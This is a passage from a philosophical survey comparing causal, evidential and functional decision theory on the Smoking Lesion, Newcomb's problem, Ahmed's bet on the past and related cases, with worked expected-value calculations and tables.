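| Nerve | refrain | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When the lesion works by giving people the nerve to shoot, FDT recommends refraining, because most people who can carry out a decision to shoot will miss. A CDT agent who intervenes directly on her act still values shooting at 2 before she deliberates, since she imagines herself pulling the trigger whether or not she has the nerve. She could avoid the disagreement by treating *trying* to shoot as her option, which she also values at −4. The two theories disagree here about what the agent controls, not about any prediction.

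Levinstein and Soares also discuss Egan's Psychopath Button, where the difference is deeper. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares find it most natural to read psychopathy as a disposition to do certain things in certain circumstances. That disposition depends on the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, and she refrains. A CDT agent treats whether she is a psychopath as fixed and, on Joyce's account, ends up with a small probability of pressing.

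Nobody predicts the agent in this case, but FDT still disagrees with CDT, for its own reason. That reason does not apply to damaged tissue, and Levinstein and Soares admit that one could treat psychopathy as a similar condition, one that affects people without going through their reasoning. FDT would then have to treat the button like the Murder Lesion.

### A bet the agent is certain to lose

Pruss (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, connects Egan's cases to a more general difficulty. He says that an agent would ideally compare her options using the true account of how outcomes depend on her actions, and that Egan's cases show CDT does not always estimate this comparison well. If determinism is true, then, barring miracles, that account is incompatible with at least one of her options, so applying CDT requires her to evaluate something that could not happen.

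Ahmed uses this difficulty to construct a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a manuscript later published as *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets that pay out if P is true. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1. She accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie believes that the past and the laws determine everything she does, but that she is still free in the sense that it is worth asking what she should do.

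| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower) | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie cannot affect the distant past, so CDT evaluates both bets using the same credence p in P. In dollars, Bet 1 is worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would lower her hand, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. If she follows CDT, a bookmaker who kept offering her the bets could take a dollar from her every time. EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, so it recommends Bet 2.

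CDT reaches its answer because of how causal theorists usually understand "if I were to raise my hand". Following the philosopher David Lewis, they imagine a world with the same past as the actual world until shortly before the act, when a small miracle makes Suzie raise her hand. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting at 10 to 1 that someone will break the laws of nature in the next few minutes, which Suzie is certain will not happen.

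Ahmed considers the objection that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. He replies that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even in that problem, but everyone he has asked prefers Bet 2, including causal theorists, who insist that CDT must somehow agree. Suzie also doesn't have to believe in anything as fantastic as a perfect predictor, only in determinism, which many sensible people accept. The argument does not need strict determinism either. Suppose the laws only make it 80% likely that the past matches her act in the relevant way. Ahmed changes the prizes so that Bet 1 wins $3 or loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3. CDT still recommends Bet 1, which loses 20 cents on average, over Bet 2, which gains 20 cents on average.

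In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz reports a weak intuition in favour of Bet 1. He regards P as in effect a prediction that Suzie will lower her hand. It would be good news for this prediction to have been made, but she controls only whether she takes the bet with the better payoffs. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco responds to Ahmed and to a related argument by Adam Elga, and similarly emphasises that laws serve as predictors.

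Schwarz also suspects that Ahmed's presentation encourages people to imagine a different bet. Billy cannot inspect the world of 10 million BC, so readers naturally suppose that he will watch Suzie's hand and infer whether P is true. If he does, her payoff depends on what she does now, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Similarly, if P means only that the past *causes* her to lower her hand, she can make it false by raising her hand. The conflict arises only if the payoff depends on the past itself. Schwarz does find a companion case troubling. In it, an agent who wants to tell the truth must affirm or deny a deterministic theory of the laws that she has strong reason to believe, and CDT seems to recommend denying it.

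### Kment's combination of the two theories

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment accepts Ahmed's verdict on the bet but thinks CDT is right about the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and his theory is meant to explain both. He calls a fact *unaffected* if the agent's decision has no causal influence on it. The main examples are the past and the laws of nature. On his theory, an agent evaluating an option should assume that there are possible worlds in which she takes it and every unaffected fact is as it actually is, and she should consider only those worlds. In his view, imagining a world where a fact she knows to be unaffected is different would be wishful thinking.

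In the bet on the past, Suzie knows that the past and the laws determine what she does, so there is no relevant world in which she raises her hand and P is true, or lowers it and P is false. Raising her hand is worth −$1 and lowering it $1, as under EDT. More generally, an agent should follow EDT if she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act and CDT if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two. Kment therefore recommends one box in Newcomb's problem to an agent who is sure that her choice is determined and two boxes to an agent who is sure that it isn't, even if the predictor is equally accurate in both cases.

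Very little credence in determinism is enough to change the answer. Suppose, to use an example that is not Kment's, that an agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not her choice is determined. EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours two by $1,000, so by Kment's formula she should take one box if she thinks it more than about 0.2% likely that the past and the laws determine her choice. Many people who think they should take both boxes presumably give determinism at least that much credence.

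The theory is also of little use to someone who wants to take one box and smoke. If she is certain that her act is determined, she should follow EDT in the Smoking Lesion too, and so refrain if smoking would still be evidence of the lesion. If she is certain that it isn't determined, she should smoke, but she should also take both boxes and choose the losing bet in Ahmed's version with chancy laws. Kment does not claim to have solved Egan's cases, which he thinks reveal a different problem with CDT.

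### Two readings of FDT

FDT's recommendation in the bet on the past depends on whether P depends subjunctively on Suzie's decision function, f. The derivations below do not come from the literature.

If P depends on f, then P is true on the supposition that f outputs "lower" and false on the supposition that it outputs "raise". Bet 2 is then worth $1 and Bet 1 is worth −$1, so FDT recommends Bet 2 and disagrees with CDT. If P does not depend on f, her credence in P stays at p whichever output she supposes. Bet 2 is then worth 11p − 10 dollars and Bet 1 is worth 11p − 1 dollars, so FDT recommends Bet 1, as CDT does.

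Being unsure about the dependence is not enough to save her from the losing bet. Let d be her probability that P depends on f. Choosing Bet 2 over Bet 1 gains $2 if it does and costs $9 if it does not, so she should choose Bet 2 only if

2d > 9(1 − d),

that is, if d is more than about 82%. With the two-boxing gene, a probability of 0.1% was enough to make her take one box.

Levinstein and Soares make remarks that support each reading. In one of their examples, Death consults an appointment book that reliably lists where the agent will be. They say the entry depends on her decision procedure even though the book does not model her. The distant past could depend on it in the same way. But they also describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and say this prediction does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. If reliability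 were enough for dependence, a perfectly reliable lesion would also depend on her decision procedure, and FDT would recommend not smoking.

A test from the forum post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* separates these examples better. Under this test, a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations she could not disrupt by choosing what source code to run. A blue-eyed agent could disrupt the correlation between eye colour and two-boxing by running code that takes one box. Suzie has no such way to break the correlation between P and her act, because under determinism the past and the laws would determine her act whatever code she ran.

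Another, more direct argument for dependence is that P is a claim about what the past and the laws jointly entail. Suppose they entail that Suzie will run f on a certain input and that her hand will follow its output. Then whether they also entail that she will lower her hand depends on what f outputs, which is a mathematical question. She can hold fixed the position of every particle in 10 million BC and every law of nature, suppose that f outputs "lower", and conclude that P is true.

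This lets her avoid a dilemma that McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes for CDT. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, if an agent in a deterministic world had chosen differently, then either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. An FDT agent supposes neither, because she holds the past and the laws fixed and imagines that a function has a different output. The same method gives the attractive answer in Schwarz's companion case. Her credence in the theory of the laws stays the same whichever output she considers, so she affirms the theory. The drawback is that at least one of her suppositions is mathematically impossible, which is what Schwarz objected to in FDT.

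The argument is weaker if P does not mention entailment. Schwarz suggests writing P out as a list of possible past states, so that the bet pays according to whether the actual past is on the list. If Billy compiled the list by working out which states would lead Suzie to lower her hand, he had to work out what f would output, much as Newcomb's predictor does. A different output would have given him a different list, so FDT still recommends Bet 2. But Billy is then predicting Suzie, so this is no longer a one-agent problem. If the list did not come from any such calculation, and she knows only that it matches her act, a different output would not change the list or the past. FDT then recommends Bet 1, and she loses her dollar as a CDT agent does.

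A logical theorist could avoid that loss by supposing that the past would have been different if f had given a different output. But the lesion in the Smoking Lesion is also part of the past, so she would then need a reason to think that it would have stayed the same.

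## From a lesion to a simulation, step by step

Anyone who wants to take one box and also smoke needs a reason to hold the lesion fixed while letting the prediction vary. One way to look for that reason is to turn a lesion into a predictor gradually and see at which step a logical theory should disagree with CDT. Neal describes four cases that do this. In the first, a lesion affects people's desire to smoke, and in the second, a lesion affects the decision rule they use. The third is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody, and the fourth is the standard problem, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistics. Neal thinks CDT gives the right answer in all four, and he asks those who reject its answer to the fourth where their disagreement begins.

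### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Nearly everyone agrees that a person should smoke if the lesion only makes her want to. To extend this verdict to a lesion that affects how she decides, Neal imagines a more ordinary case, in which someone notices that people whose decisions she considers rational get cancer more often than people whose decisions she considers foolish. This could happen if one gene affected both thinking and cancer risk. It would be odd for her to start deciding foolishly to stay healthy, and Neal wonders whether anyone could coherently do so.

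He also asks whether she should pay for a test that shows whether she has the lesion. A CDT agent would not, because she would smoke whatever the result. With the usual stakes, an EDT agent who expects to refrain without the test would pay up to $1,000 for it. Once she knew the result, smoking would give her no further evidence about the lesion, so she would smoke either way. Neal finds this clearly irrational. Ahmed argues, about a similar test in Newcomb's problem, that the information changes what the act is evidence of, so it can be rational to act differently before and after receiving it. This is consistent, but the EDT agent still pays for a result knowing that she will smoke whatever it is.

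Neal argues that FDT should agree with CDT about both lesions. Other people may run the agent's function, but what they do has no effect on her health. Only one instance of the function is therefore relevant, so choosing its output amounts to choosing the act.

This seems right and matches Yudkowsky's treatment of the chewing-gum gene, so the second case gives a logical decision theorist no reason to disagree with CDT.

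### One prediction for everyone

In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box. If her estimate is more than half, she puts $1,000,000 in every participant's opaque box. Otherwise she leaves them all empty. The participants know a number R and that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but they don't know which. To find a suitable R, the predictor guesses a value, persuades a sample of people that they face the problem with that value, and counts their choices. She repeats this until the guess matches the count.

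Suppose that R is 0.8. A participant with no other information starts out thinking that the two shares are equally likely. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority:

P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, her box is 80% likely to be empty if she takes both. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. CDT recommends taking both, as usual.

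One-boxers cannot defend their choice here by pointing to their wealth. If anyone finds the million, everyone does, and the two-boxers in any population leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. People in each group take their own choice as a sign of what the majority does, so one-boxers expect to find the million and two-boxers expect not to.

Neal asks what could explain the correlation if the population were the adults of Toronto. The climate might influence how people think, or many of them might share a gene or have bought the same book. No participant could list all the possibilities. Neal sees an advantage in causal reasoning because it doesn't require her to list them, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever explanation is correct.

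He leaves open what FDT recommends. This is the first case in the series where the payoff depends on anyone's decision, so it is the first where FDT could disagree with CDT. The people in the sample believed they faced the same problem as the participant, and some may have reasoned as she does.

But the agent's function matters only if enough people run it. When R is 0.8, the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, so a different output could reverse the majority only if more than 30% of the sample ran the function. (This calculation and the FDT calculations below are not from the literature.) FDT recommends one box if her probability d that the function's output decides the majority is more than 0.1%. If she is sure that only a tenth of Torontonians reason as she does, FDT recommends both boxes, while EDT still recommends one if she considers herself typical.

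It may be difficult to decide how many people run her function. Neal illustrates this difficulty with an election, although he uses the example to criticize EDT. A tolerant and conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. Conscientious people also tend to make similar decisions about whether to vote, so her vote would be evidence of a high turnout among her opponents. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, which Neal finds bizarre.

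An FDT agent could reply that her opponents have different preferences and so run a different function. But if both groups use the same reasoning to decide whether voting is worth the trouble, it is hard to be confident that their decisions can vary independently.

### Prediction by category

In the standard problem, Neal's predictor sorts people into categories and uses records of how often people in each category have taken one box. She may randomise some predictions to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In his example, Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and the two groups still differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor might consult church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. She is right 80% of the time.

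The participants must not know enough to infer the prediction before they choose. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Because her classmates have just jeered at someone for taking one box, she can infer that the oracle expects her to take both and has left the opaque box empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box's contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes.

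EDT recommends taking one box when the participants are suitably ignorant. Neal thinks EDT goes wrong here because there are so many possible causes. The Smoking Lesion has only two possibilities, and anyone can picture both and see that smoking is better in each. In the town, a person's background might link her choice to the prediction in countless ways. Neal argues that if she knew the actual link in full detail, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible link, he concludes that she should take both even without knowing which link is actual. He suspects that one-boxers engage in what the psychologists Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking, which people are more prone to when they are uncertain.

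This argument assumes something that a logical theorist denies, though a causal theorist will find it convincing. The participant's choice could be linked to the records if many of the people in them ran her own decision function. If she knew this, FDT could still recommend one box, because a different output would have changed the records and so perhaps the prediction. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical", and it does require her to imagine that strangers acted differently in the past. But an FDT agent makes the same kind of supposition about a predictor's model. If that is acceptable, we have no reason to reject this one merely because the other instances are people.

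The number of such people needed depends on how the predictor uses her records. If she fills the boxes in a category only when most of its members took one box, the agent's function has to determine enough choices to change the majority, as in the impersonal problem. She might instead fill each box with a probability equal to the category's recorded share of one-boxers. If the function accounts for a share s of the record, then changing its output changes the chance of a full box by s, and FDT recommends taking one box if s is more than one in a thousand.

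Neal argues that FDT faces a dilemma. If it recommends two boxes when the predictor uses categories, its defenders can no longer claim that it succeeds where CDT fails. If it recommends one, it depends on the extravagant hypothetical. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raises a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his examples, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or might have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. He thinks that such predictors greatly outnumber those that run the agent's algorithm, and that FDT therefore recommends two boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

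This is correct about the coloured box but too hasty about the Scots. If the predictor learned about the Scots by watching them face the same choice, some of them may have run the agent's function. Still, FDT recommends taking both boxes in many cases where the predictor has an excellent record. Anyone who favours taking one box because of the record alone should prefer EDT.

### Prediction by simulation

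Neal doubts that categories could make a predictor 99.99% accurate. Some people's choices might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface, or whether a pencil breaks while they are working through the problem. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail. If functionalism is right that consciousness depends on the functions a system carries out, the simulation would be conscious too. A participant who knew this could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one.

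That changes CDT's advice. Suppose that she thinks the two equally likely, and that even if she is the simulation, she wants the real participant to do well. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends it. The same reasoning would lead a CDT agent to take one box in Treutlein's second version of Coin Flip Creation, where Omega simulates her.

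The argument works only if she cares about the real participant. If she cared only about herself, she would have nothing to gain in the simulation, which presumably ends soon after she decides. She should then act as if she were real and take both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to one's own.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and predicts the choice that most of them make. If participants can randomise, they do best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns them eight cents more on average than always taking one box. He concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated participants as one person who must always choose the same act. An FDT agent can avoid this mistake by treating the probability as the output of her function, so that all four instances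 share the probability but their random choices can differ.

Neal suggests that simulation makes FDT superfluous, because the clearest cases of subjunctive dependence involve a very accurate model, and there CDT already recommends one box. He acknowledges that there may be intermediate cases, where a model is too good to count as statistics but not good enough to be conscious. For example, a predictor might learn which decision theory an agent follows and work through its equations on paper to predict her choice. The agent knows she is not the calculation on paper, so if she follows CDT she takes both boxes. If she follows FDT she takes one, because the predictor has computed her decision function. People rarely follow any theory closely enough for this to work, so such cases may be as rare among people as Neal suspects, but they would be common among agents that reliably follow a known rule.

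### Lesions that depend on a prediction

The cases so far replace the lesion with a predictor, but a variant from a forum discussion keeps both. Before a person is born, Omega predicts whether she will smoke and gives her the cancer-causing lesion if and only if it predicts that she will. The lesion does not affect whether she smokes. The commenter who proposed the case thinks she should not smoke, because the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

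Suppose that Omega models how people decide and is right 99% of the time, and that the other numbers are those of the standard lesion. If an FDT agent's function outputs "refrain", her chance of escaping cancer is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

and refraining is worth $980,200. If it outputs "smoke", the chance is 0.0198, and smoking is worth $20,800. FDT recommends refraining. CDT still recommends smoking, because Omega settled the matter before she was born.

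This lesion could be the same damaged tissue as the standard one, and just as old, but FDT treats the two differently because of how they arose. This difference justifies a logical theorist in letting some past facts vary in her hypotheticals while holding others fixed. A past fact varies if the process that produced it included computing her decision, and an ordinary lesion stays fixed because its process did not.

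The agent may not know how the correlation arose. Another forum writer imagined a device with a two-position dial implanted in people's brains. Everyone whose dial is in the first position smokes and dies of cancer, and everyone else does neither. Scientists can't tell whether the device detects people's choices or causes them. The writer would refrain from smoking in either case. A critic objected that if the device causes the choices, convincing everyone to stop smoking would not save anybody, because the dials would stay where they were. The writer answered that anyone who could be convinced must already have had a dial in the second position.

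Both points are sound, and the dispute resembles the one about Coin Flip Creation. An FDT agent doesn't have to know whether the device writes or reads if she holds the dial fixed in the first case and lets it vary in the second. With the usual stakes, she should refrain if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the device predicts her.

The dial, like the perfectly correlated lesion described earlier, has no exceptions. Chris Leong, the forum writer who compared that lesion with a perfect predictor, offers his own explanation of why people hold the lesion fixed but let the prediction vary. In each case, imagining a different act means breaking some link in the story. The link between a brain and its decision is very tight, and breaking it would take an extra device that overrides the brain. The lesion affects the brain only through hormones, so it is easy to imagine that the hormones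 never arrive, which contradicts the story but not biology. People accept that this is still the same problem because the lesion still causes cancer, whereas a predictor who failed to predict would have no role left.

This is a plausible account of how people react to the two stories. It is less suitable as a basis for advice, because it makes the right choice depend partly on conventions about what counts as the same story. It also doesn't extend to the lesion that affects people's decision rule, since that lesion helps determine how the brain decides. The dependence explanation covers both lesions.

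### MacAskill's objection about small changes

If FDT recommends two boxes for a marker and one box for a model, its recommendation must change at some point between them. MacAskill objects that any such point would be arbitrary. He begins with a physical process S, like the lesion, that makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then supposes that S works through another agent, who inspects S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and fills her opaque box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to switch to one box, and he sees no reason why going through another agent should matter so much. He adds that there could be many agents in between, who understand what they are doing to varying degrees.

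He also imagines making S itself more complicated by small steps until it amounts to a predictor. At some step, FDT's advice would change from taking two boxes to taking one. He finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change to S could alter what someone ought to do.

FDT's defenders can dispute the first version. An inspector who checks S and follows a fixed rule is only reading a marker, as Omega might do with the two-boxing gene. One commenter on the critique argued that S would still be upstream of the decision. If so, FDT still recommends taking both boxes. Its recommendation changes only if the inspector works out what the person will decide.

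The gradual version is harder to answer. Several commenters replied that the advice of any theory that recommends the best option will sometimes change abruptly. A traveller who prefers the cheaper of two similar hotels will switch when a one-penny rise makes the other hotel cheaper. CDT's advice also changes suddenly as an agent becomes more confident in one causal structure.

### A predictor who sometimes models the agent

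A simple mixture of the two kinds of predictor shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that with probability q the predictor models the agent's decision perfectly. Otherwise she reads a fixed marker, such as a birthmark, and fills the opaque box with probability m. The birthmark doesn't depend on how anyone decides. Under FDT, the two choices are worth

one box: [q + (1 − q)m] × $1,000,000

two boxes: (1 − q)m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

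The difference is q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, whatever m is, so FDT recommends one box when q is more than 0.001. The table gives the values when m is one half.

| Chance that the predictor models the agent (q) | Value of one box | Value of two boxes | FDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | two |
| 0.0005 | $500,250 | $500,750 | two |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | either |
| 0.002 | $501,000 | $500,000 | one |
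| 0.1 | $550,000 | $451,000 | one |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one |

The values change smoothly with q, even though the choice switches at a threshold. When q rises from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the advantage of taking one box rises from −$100 to $100, so an agent who slightly misjudges q near the threshold loses very little. In this case, FDT's change of advice is no more arbitrary than the traveller's change of hotel.

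CDT can have the same threshold if the model is a conscious simulation. Suppose a CDT agent accepts Neal's argument and divides her credence between being real and being simulated in proportion to the expected number of each. Her credence that she is the simulation is then q / (1 + q). She expects to gain from taking one box when q × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or again when q is above 0.001. If the model is only a calculation on paper, a CDT agent takes both boxes at every value of q.

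### When does a process model a decision?

The mixture works as a reply to MacAskill only when the agent is unsure which of two clear mechanisms is at work. Each step in his sequence has a single mechanism, and the agent may know every physical detail of it. If she does, it is unclear what q would be a probability of.

She could instead ask how much the output of her function affects the chance that the box is full:

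P(full | do(f = one box)) − P(full | do(f = two boxes))

FDT recommends one box whenever this difference is more than 0.001. If the difference grew gradually as S became more like a predictor, a sudden change in the choice would again not be strange. But to calculate the difference, she has to know what S would have done if f had returned something else, and that is what is in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the prediction and the act must match "insofar as" the predictor made no errors. This wording allows for partial dependence, but it assumes that the predictor is computing the agent's decision. A lesion in someone who never smokes is not an error in the way a calculator's wrong sum is, because the lesion was not computing anything about her.

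MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which processes compute what. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two machines compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning abroad, but the same function if it has the opposite meaning there. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which description is right, and that the same is true of a predictor's simulation. A very permissive account of computation would create a further problem, because some part of the American economy might then happen to count as running the agent's algorithm, and she would have to suppose that the economy changed whenever she considered a different choice.

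One commenter replied that if suffering depends on which computations are taking place, theories of consciousness need facts about computation too. Dependence might also be partly subjective, as probabilities are for many Bayesians. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post, offers a more practical proposal, which counts two algorithms as equivalent only if someone can build the equivalence. Its agent takes the act CDT recommends as a default, then searches for equivalences that are likely to hold.

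This seems to handle the calculators, because a simple device that reverses the sign would translate one display into the other. Nobody could build a comparable device to read an agent's decision off the economy. But the proposal needs a limit on how much the device may compute, because a translator that computed the decision itself could make almost any process look equivalent to the agent.

A logical theorist can't ignore these doubts, because with the usual stakes even small ones can change her advice. Suppose that in the standard Smoking Lesion she gives probability d to the lesion being present exactly when her function outputs "smoke", and otherwise treats its presence as fixed. Refraining then gains her an expected d × 0.98 × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so FDT recommends smoking only if d is below about 0.1%. She can reasonably be that confident if the lesion is damaged tissue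 that merely gives people a craving. If it influences how they reason, that confidence is harder to justify without an account of what it takes to model a decision.

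## What counts as doing well in these cases

Defenders of each theory say that its agents do better. *Did EDT get it right all along?* calls taking one box in Coin Flip Creation "the winning action". Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents get more utility than EDT agents in the Smoking Lesion and more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists answer that someone who takes both boxes always leaves with $1,000 more than she would have got by taking only one. Each claim is true on some measure of success, so much of the disagreement is about which measure to use.

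### Three averages

Let A be a person's act, D the decision theory she follows and U her payoff. Writers use at least three averages, and seldom say which one they mean:

- The *act average*, E[U | A = a], is the average payoff of people who perform an act.
- The *follower average*, E[U | D = d], is the average payoff of people who follow a theory.
- The *installation average*, E[U | do(D = d)], is what the average payoff would be if someone made everyone follow the theory.

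An agent whose credences match the frequencies maximises the act average by following EDT. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent who learns by choosing whatever has worked well before ends up following EDT. So a high act average is weak support for EDT, because EDT already recommends maximising that average. Causal theorists have always granted that people who don't smoke in the Smoking Lesion live longer.

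The table gives the averages for the Smoking Lesion, assuming the lesion is present in half the population overall, in 80% of smokers and in 20% of refrainers. Everyone who follows CDT smokes, and everyone who follows EDT refrains.

| Average | Smoking, or CDT | Refraining, or EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $207,000 | $794,000 |
| Follower, if the lesion affects only desires | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Follower, if 80% of CDT's followers and 20% of EDT's have the lesion | $207,000 | $794,000 |
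| Installation | $501,000 | $500,000 |

The third row describes a lesion like Neal's, which influences which decision rule people choose. People who follow CDT then die young more often, although following CDT does them no harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose judging agents by "utility achieved", meaning the average payoff we would expect them to get if they faced a problem repeatedly. They say that the best agent by this standard takes one box and smokes. That claim is false for Neal's lesion if "utility achieved" is the follower average, so they need the installation average or something close to it to support the claim.

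In Coin Flip Creation, agents who take one box average $1,000,000, and agents who take two average $1,000. If Omega controls its creations by giving them a theory, followers of one-boxing and two-boxing theories have these same averages. If Omega instead overrides its creations, every theory's followers average $500,500.

The installation average is undefined because the coin fixes the act. Suppose someone tries to make all of Omega's creations follow EDT. If Omega still gets the act it wants from each of them, the average is $500,500, as it would be for any other theory. If the attempt succeeds after Omega has filled the boxes, everyone takes one box and the average is $500,000, compared with $501,000 for CDT. But then tails agents take one box, which the problem rules out. Adding a simulation doesn't help, because installing EDT before it would make the average $1,000,000 and installing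 EDT after it would make the average $500,000, and either would break the coin's control over the act.

Treutlein concedes that an impartial observer would just see Omega forcing people to pick. He thinks the case shows that evidence from one's own acts is useful "from the inside view". An agent facing the boxes cannot install anything in anyone, so setting the installation average aside is reasonable. But the remaining support for one-boxing is mostly the act average, which a causal theorist doesn't accept as a standard for choosing.

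### Installing a theory in a population

Sjölander makes the installation average precise, using the Smoking Lesion as his running example. He takes the position of a policy-maker who could influence how people decide, perhaps through education, and who wants to know which theory to promote. His model is a set of equations, each of which gives the causes of one variable:

lesion = f₁(e₁)

theory = f₂(e₂)

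beliefs = f₃(theory, e₃)

act = f₄(theory, beliefs, lesion, e₄)

cancer = f₅(lesion, act, e₅)

utility = f₆(act, cancer, e₆)

The terms e₁ to e₆ stand for everything else that affects each variable, such as the parents' genes for the lesion. An agent is one complete set of values for these terms, which determines everything about her, including what she would have got by acting differently. To evaluate a theory, one intervenes on the second variable to give everyone that theory, then recomputes the average utility.

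Besides EDT and CDT, Sjölander considers a proposal of his own, *personal decision theory*. His CDT agent chooses the act that would have the best average result if everyone in the population performed it. His personal decision theorist chooses the act that she believes would have the best result for her. For example, suppose that smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke and 60% would do well. If everyone followed personal decision theory and knew which group they were in, everyone would do well. (The percentages are illustrative. Sjölander lets smoking cause cancer in some people, which the standard case excludes.)

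He assumes that the followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. He then proves that CDT has at least as high an installation average as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including EDT, and that personal decision theory has at least as high an average as any theory. Both results hold in the Smoking Lesion, even if the lesion influences which theory people follow. His framework therefore gives the usual verdict against EDT there, and extends it to Neal's lesion.

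The assumption about beliefs matters a lot. Sjölander's EDT agents count as well informed if they know how smoking and utility were correlated before the intervention. He notes that the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT. Once everyone follows EDT, the old statistics no longer describe anyone. So EDT does badly only if its followers keep trusting those statistics, which is a version of Demski's complaint about the original case. This doesn't help EDT much, since nobody can do better than CDT's followers with these payoffs.

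For personal decision theory, the same assumption requires the agent to know exactly what she would get from each act, so it is not surprising that nobody can do better. In the standard Smoking Lesion, this knowledge doesn't change her choice. Smoking is worth an extra $1,000 to everyone, so she smokes, as CDT recommends. In the Murder Lesion, she would know whether she was going to miss. With Joyce's numbers, a population of agents who knew this would average 8, compared with 2 if everyone shot, but only because they had information that the problem withholds. Without that information, personal decision theory looks like what most philosophers already mean by CDT, and Sjölander himself suspects that some of them intended it.

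If the smoke-lovers already have the habit of smoking, Treutlein's robots are an exception to the ranking of CDT above EDT. Sjölander's results don't cover these robots because they can act differently even with the same theory and information, since each robot evaluates everyone's outcomes by its own preferences.

In Newcomb's problem, the theory an agent follows can affect her utility through the prediction as well as through her act. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of an empty box would rise if the policy-maker installed CDT instead of EDT. CDT then has the higher installation average only if

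Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If she can detect how people decide and is 99% accurate, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins by $979,000. Sjölander assumes the predictor responds the same way to any two theories that recommend the same act, so every theory that recommends taking one box ties with EDT.

He mentions FDT's decision variable only in a footnote and doesn't rank the theory. But by his measure, FDT would tie with CDT in the Smoking Lesion and with EDT in Newcomb's problem with the more perceptive predictor, and neither CDT nor EDT does as well in both. That is the strongest form of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about utility. A causal theorist can accept it and still take both boxes. The policy-maker installs the theory before the prediction, so installing it causes the box to be full, as a binding commitment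 would.

The installation average is also less neutral than it seems. In Ahmed's bet on the past, EDT's followers win and CDT's followers lose. But installing a theory in Suzie by intervention would leave the distant past unchanged, so P would be equally likely whichever theory was installed, and the theory that recommends Bet 1 would do $9 better. An evidential theorist has no reason to accept this result, since it depends on the same supposition about the past that led CDT to recommend Bet 1.

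### Opportunities and decisions

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is that one-boxers must be doing something right because they are rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, answers it by distinguishing between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. A one-boxer finds a full box and a two-boxer usually doesn't, so comparing their winnings doesn't test how well each used what she had. Wells argues that a different problem supports a sound argument of the same kind, which counts against EDT.

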